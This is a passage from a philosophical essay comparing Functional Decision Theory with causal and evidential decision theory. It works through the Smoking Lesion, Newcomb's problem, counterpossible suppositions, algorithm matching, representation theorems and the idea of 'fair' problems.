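An FDT agent reasons that their genes would be the same whatever their function returned, so two-boxing is worth $1,000 more. Bentham's Bulldog uses this case to argue against defining FDT as choosing the output an agent would most like to learn that their algorithm produces. Under that definition, FDT would recommend one-boxing here and would be the same theory as updateless EDT.

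The Smoking Lesion has the same structure. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version, people with the lesion develop a fatal cancer 99% of the time, and people without it 1% of the time. Smoking is worth $1,000 and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000. An FDT agent smokes. Let s be the probability of having the lesion given a policy of smoking, and r the probability given a policy of abstaining. Updateless EDT recommends abstaining if

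0.98(s − r) × $1,000,000 > $1,000

This holds whenever s exceeds r by more than about a tenth of a percentage point.

But the lesion may not be correlated with the *policy*. If it only produces an urge, an agent can have a policy for what to do on feeling the urge, and that policy need not be evidence of the lesion. Updateless EDT then recommends smoking too. Sjölander (2026) points out in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory* that if someone strictly follows EDT or CDT, their theory and beliefs determine their act, so a lesion can influence the act only by influencing one of those. MacDermott and colleagues say that philosophers doubt whether the Smoking Lesion is well defined. Still, a gene could conceivably incline people towards a particular decision theory, and then the two theories would give different advice.

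If we think smoking is the right choice even then, we have a reason to prefer FDT. But smoking is right because the agent has no influence over the lesion, and causal decision theorists give a very similar reason for two-boxing. A defender of FDT has to explain why a prediction differs from a lesion, and the explanation relies on the idea that the predictor's answer depends on the agent's function.

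### Supposing an impossibility

An FDT agent who will one-box must consider what would happen if their function returned "two-box", which is logically impossible. Yudkowsky and Soares consider having the agent instead imagine using a *different* function. This doesn't help, because the predictor modelled the function the agent actually has, so the agent would still have to suppose that this function behaved like another one.

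Yudkowsky and Soares call the difficulty technical rather than philosophical, because mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may be false. The comparison fits an agent who has not yet worked out what FDT recommends, but it fits less well when the agent knows that FDT recommends one-boxing and must still imagine it recommending two-boxing.

Schwarz has three more specific worries:

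- In mathematics, anything follows from a contradiction. If FDT in fact recommends one-boxing, then supposing that it recommends two-boxing implies that the large box is empty, that it is full, and that it contains a round square.
- An agent who makes the supposition presumably stays certain of basic arithmetic, which entails that the supposition is false. Their credences then no longer obey the laws of probability.
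- It is unclear how much else to change. If FDT returned a different answer in one problem, would it still return the same answers in others? If not, FDT could recommend an act because of the benefits of a different act in a different problem.

The blog post *Contaminated Worlds Theory* illustrates the last worry with arithmetic. If 6288 + 1048 were not 7336, addition might have a single exception, or "1048" might name another number, or no number might equal itself. The post tentatively suggests discarding every imagined world in which one could prove a contradiction, which would leave only the act that FDT actually recommends. But a function that always returned "two-box" would pass the same test. The test only confirms what a function returns, so we can't use it to choose which function to use.

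Defenders reply that CDT has a similar gap. Its formula takes a causal graph as an input, but the theory doesn't specify what causes what. Yudkowsky and Soares ask that FDT also be allowed to take a graph as given, one that shows logical dependence as well as causation. This is a fair answer to the charge that FDT's formula is meaningless, because someone who has the graph can do the calculation.

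A graph of logical dependence is harder to obtain than a causal graph, however. MacDermott and colleagues describe an experiment that could give an agent the information CDT needs. Researchers would find similar people facing the same problem, assign them acts at random in a way no predictor could have foreseen, and record the results. For updateless CDT, they would assign policies instead of acts. EDT needs only observation. Nobody has described a corresponding procedure for logical dependence, even in principle. Yudkowsky and Soares acknowledge this and call it perhaps the largest open problem for their theory.

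They also argue that CDT itself involves impossible suppositions, because it imagines the agent's act changing while their function stays the same. Schwarz denies this, because when we ask what would happen if someone one-boxed, we can imagine their function returning "one-box" as well. CDT's suppositions are still disputed in cases involving determinism, such as that of the raised arm. Fusco's *Absolution of a Causal Decision Theorist* defends CDT against another dilemma of this kind, due to Adam Elga. So CDT has trouble with some unusual problems, while FDT needs a counterpossible whenever it evaluates an act it does not recommend.

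### When two processes run the same algorithm

Even with a theory of such suppositions, an FDT agent would have to know which parts of the world run their function. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill doubts that there is always a fact about this. His example is a foreign calculator that works like ours except that it shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't. The calculator gives the negative of each sum if the sign means "negative" there too, but does ordinary addition in an unfamiliar notation if the sign means "positive". MacAskill thinks nothing about the machine itself determines which algorithm it runs. By the same reasoning, whether a predictor ran the agent's algorithm would depend on how we interpret the predictor.

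A more generous standard has the opposite problem. If a physical system runs a computation whenever some suitable mapping exists between its states and the computation's steps, then some part of the US economy may also be running the agent's algorithm. Under FDT, the agent would then have to consider how the economy would differ if they two-boxed.

*Pragmatic FDT and predictors as game theory* offers the most detailed reply. It gives up on saying when two algorithms are really the same and asks only whether one can relabel the inputs and outputs of one process to get the other. The two calculators pass this test, since we need only reverse the sign. A pragmatic FDT agent then decides in four steps:

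1. Work out which act CDT recommends and its expected utility.
2. Look for processes elsewhere in the world that probably match the agent's own decision process after relabelling.
3. For each match, find the best policy on the assumption that choosing it also sets the matching process, allowing for the chance that the match is not real.
4. Adopt the best such policy if it beats the CDT act. Otherwise do what CDT recommends.

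According to the post, a match must be useful as well as likely. The agent must understand how a change in their policy would be reflected in the other process and affect their payoff, and nobody has proposed a match of that kind between a brain and the US economy. Agents can test for matches with ordinary methods, such as comparing source code, looking for inputs on which two processes differ, or running randomized trials to check that a predictor is not just reading a gene.

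The fourth step needs repair. Suppose the predictor is a perfect simulator and the agent, knowing how pragmatic FDT works, is almost certain that they will one-box. They are then almost certain that the large box is full, so taking both boxes has an expected value of nearly $1,001,000 under CDT. One-boxing is worth only $1,000,000, which doesn't beat the CDT act, so the agent takes both boxes. The comparison should use what the agent would get if the simulation followed CDT too, which is $1,000. That change is easy to make, but it means the baseline can't simply be CDT's own estimate.

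MacAskill also objects that most predictors don't run anyone's algorithm. A predictor might rely only on the fact that Scots tend to one-box and the English to two-box, or on having painted the small box the agent's favourite colour. FDT would treat these as mere correlations and recommend two-boxing, although the appeal of one-boxing doesn't seem to depend on how the predictor works. FDT's recommendation might also flip because of a change that matters little. If a lesion directly determined whether the large box was full, FDT would recommend two-boxing. If someone inspected the lesion, inferred what the agent would do and filled the box accordingly, FDT might recommend one-boxing.

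*Pragmatic FDT* accepts that the advice changes. The agent should two-box against a predictor who relies on nationality, and usually against a perceptive human, but one-box against a simulator. The advice changes again if the agent is clever enough to detect whether they are in the simulation, in which case they should one-box inside it and two-box outside. On this account, the advice changes when the agent's policy starts or stops controlling the prediction.

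This explains the jumps, but it leaves FDT with fewer implications for ordinary life. A commenter on *Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* argues that FDT would not recommend that a hitchhiker pay a human driver, because a driver who reads facial expressions is not running the hitchhiker's algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares would probably answer that the driver's rough model of the hitchhiker is enough. Neither side can show that it is right about what FDT recommends without an account of how rough a model can be. Updateless EDT avoids the question because it requires only a correlation between the hitchhiker's policy and the driver's decision.

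### The missing representation theorem

Decision theorists often support a theory with a *representation theorem*, which shows that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms will choose as if they were maximizing expected utility in the theory's sense. The axioms then show what the theory requires of an agent. Such a theorem would be especially useful for FDT, since the case against it concerns which principles of preference it violates. FDT gives up Causal/Evidential Dominance and the unrestricted Guaranteed Principle, and in some cases Statewise Preference Dominance, and a representation theorem would show which principles it keeps.

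Yudkowsky and Soares say they can use a theorem that James Joyce proved for a broad class of theories. The theorem does not specify how an agent should suppose that they perform an act, so Yudkowsky and Soares use FDT's kind of supposition. Schwarz replies that FDT does not meet the theorem's conditions. The theorem requires an agent's credences to remain coherent under a supposition, and they may not if the supposition is impossible.

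Joyce also requires that supposing an act makes the act certain. FDT breaks this rule in the blackmail case. It evaluates refusing by supposing that the victim's function returns "refuse", but then the blackmailer would probably never have made the threat, and the victim would probably not be refusing anything. Schwarz considers a representation theorem optional for a new theory, but thinks Yudkowsky and Soares should not claim one they don't have.

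Neither complaint applies to updateless EDT. Having a particular policy is an ordinary possibility, and supposing that an agent has that policy makes it certain that they do, even if they never face a situation that calls for it.

### Treating the predictor as a player

Another way to give FDT content is to describe its problems as games. In an exchange that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published as *Decisions are for making bad outcomes inconsistent* (2017), a correspondent suggests that the fault lies in people's failure to formalize problems with very good predictors, not in their decision theories, and that standard game theory gives the right answer once the problems are formalized. In an online comment, Nicolas Macé explains that this works by treating the predictor as a second player who observes what the decision-maker does and makes the best response to it.

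A game in *extensive form* is a tree that shows who moves when, what each player knows at that point, and what they receive at the end. If z ranges over the ways the game can end, the value of a policy π is

V(π) = Σ P(z | π) · u(z)

Every policy is a strategy the player could have, so the calculation doesn't involve counterpossibles.

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026) applies this approach to a learning program. The program one-boxes with some probability p, and a predictor with accuracy α reads that policy and predicts one-boxing with probability p(2α − 1) + (1 − α). With Newcomb's usual sums, the policy is worth

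$1,000,000 × [p(2α − 1) + 1 − α] + $1,000 × (1 − p)

Raising p from 0 to 1 adds $1,000,000(2α − 1) and costs $1,000, so the program should always one-box if α is above 0.5005, the same threshold as for an EDT agent in the original problem. In the experiments, the program consistently found the best policy for each level of accuracy.

The method gives definite answers only after somebody has drawn the tree. For the twin prisoner's dilemma, we could draw two players who each make one move, and standard game theory would then recommend defecting. We could also draw a single player whose one choice determines both moves, and that player should obviously cooperate. Choosing between these trees means deciding whether the twins share an algorithm. Similarly, in the gene case, the modeller has to decide whether the predictor responds to the agent's policy or to an earlier chance event.

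V(π) also does not show that a player should carry out each step of the best policy, which is what defenders and critics of resolute choice dispute. The reply does give a precise criterion for policies, but updateless EDT and updateless CDT can use it as easily as FDT can.

### Whether followers of FDT get more utility

Yudkowsky and Soares consider utility the decisive argument for FDT. They claim that FDT does better than CDT in Newcomb's problem, better than EDT in the Smoking Lesion, and better than both in Parfit's Hitchhiker. They say that everyone would be glad to hear that a beloved daughter followed FDT, and that it would be strange if parents had to hide the correct theory from their children. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares also argue that FDT agents outperform CDT and EDT agents when there are accurate predictors.

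If this means that FDT's followers are richer on average, it is false. Suppose 90% of smokers and 10% of abstainers have the lesion. Average utility is then:

Smokers: $1,000 + 0.108 × $1,000,000 = $109,000

Abstainers: 0.892 × $1,000,000 = $892,000

FDT still recommends smoking, because abstainers do better only because fewer of them have the lesion. That is a good reason, but two-boxers give the same kind of reason for why people who find a million in Newcomb's box do better. Bentham's Bulldog concludes that defenders of FDT cannot appeal to average winnings when they favour one-boxing and dismiss them when they favour abstaining.

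Sjölander proposes a more careful measure: how well people would do if a policy-maker could give everyone a particular decision theory, for instance through education. By this measure smoking is better, because teaching people to abstain would not remove any lesions. In Newcomb's problem, the better theory depends on how much the theory people follow influences the prediction. Let Δ be the probability that the predictor expects two-boxing if everyone follows CDT, minus the same probability if everyone follows EDT. CDT gains people the extra $1,000 but costs them $1,000,000 × Δ on average, so it does better only if Δ is below 0.001. If the predictor uses only age, sex and education, Δ is zero and CDT does better by $1,000. If the theory fully determines the prediction, Δ is 1 and EDT does better by $999,000.

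Sjölander doesn't define FDT, but the measure suits it well. A theory that recommends smoking, and recommends one-boxing only when the prediction depends on the theory, does as well as the better of CDT and EDT in each case. This is the best version of the argument from utility, because it doesn't count lesions against smoking. But FDT may not always do this well. Sjölander's examples of what a theory might influence include eye movements and body language. If FDT treats these as mere correlates of the choice, its followers two-box, the predictor predicts this, and they do worse than followers of EDT.

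Critics can accept the measure and still reject FDT. Sjölander proves that if people's beliefs are accurate and a theory affects utility only through the acts it recommends, CDT does at least as well as any theory that gives everyone the same advice. People who follow one-boxing theories do better in Newcomb's problem because the theory they follow also affects the prediction. A causal decision theorist can treat following such a theory as another useful disposition that leads to irrational acts.

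### Fair problems

Yudkowsky and Soares restrict their claim to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does in that problem. They say they have found no intuitively fair problem where FDT does worse than a rival theory.

Yudkowsky and Soares also admit that they can't define fairness precisely. Suppose someone keeps a copy of an FDT agent and punishes anybody who acts as the copy does. The FDT agent always loses and a CDT agent may not, though the punishment depends only on what people do. Yudkowsky and Soares think we should compare the FDT agent's result with that of a CDT agent facing a copy of a CDT agent, but they don't know how to make such substitutions in general.

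Schwarz argues that the choice of meaning for "depends" settles in advance which theory does best. If it means evidential dependence, EDT often does best. If it means causal dependence, Newcomb's problem is unfair, because the payoff depends partly on the contents of a box that the agent can't affect. FDT does well only if "depends" means roughly what it means in FDT. Bentham's Bulldog makes the same complaint about "utility", since CDT gets the most utility causally and EDT the most evidentially.

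*Why Prefer Any Decision Theory?* sets out explicit rules. The predictor can simulate the agent perfectly but can't see which theory the agent follows, and the agent knows in advance which simulations might occur. The last rule excludes Newcomb's Revenge, where a being named Omicron gives $1,000,000 to people who *would* two-box in an ordinary Newcomb problem. An FDT agent loses the million if its simulated self believes it faces an ordinary problem. If the simulated self knows it may be part of Omicron's test, it two-boxes, and the real agent leaves with $1,001,000.

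These rules may remove the disagreement they were meant to settle. As one commenter observes, a CDT agent who can't tell whether they are the simulation may be in a position to *cause* the large box to be full. Suppose the agent thinks the two possibilities equally likely and cares about what the real person receives. One-boxing adds $1,000,000 if they are the simulation and loses $1,000 if they are real:

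0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500

So the CDT agent one-boxes too. To show that FDT is better than CDT, FDT's defenders need fair problems in which the agent knows it is not a simulation, but causal decision theorists dispute whether those problems are fair.

Yudkowsky and Soares have one argument that doesn't require ranking payoffs across problems. They think an agent who follows the correct theory should have reason to keep following it. CDT fails this test because a CDT agent who expects to meet predictors has reason to become a one-boxer before the predictions are made. Some causal decision theorists, including Joyce, accept that CDT has this consequence and see nothing irrational in it. FDT is more stable in ordinary Newcomb problems, but so is updateless EDT. If a mind reader offered $1,000,000 to anyone who gave up FDT, an FDT agent would also have good reason to give it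 up.
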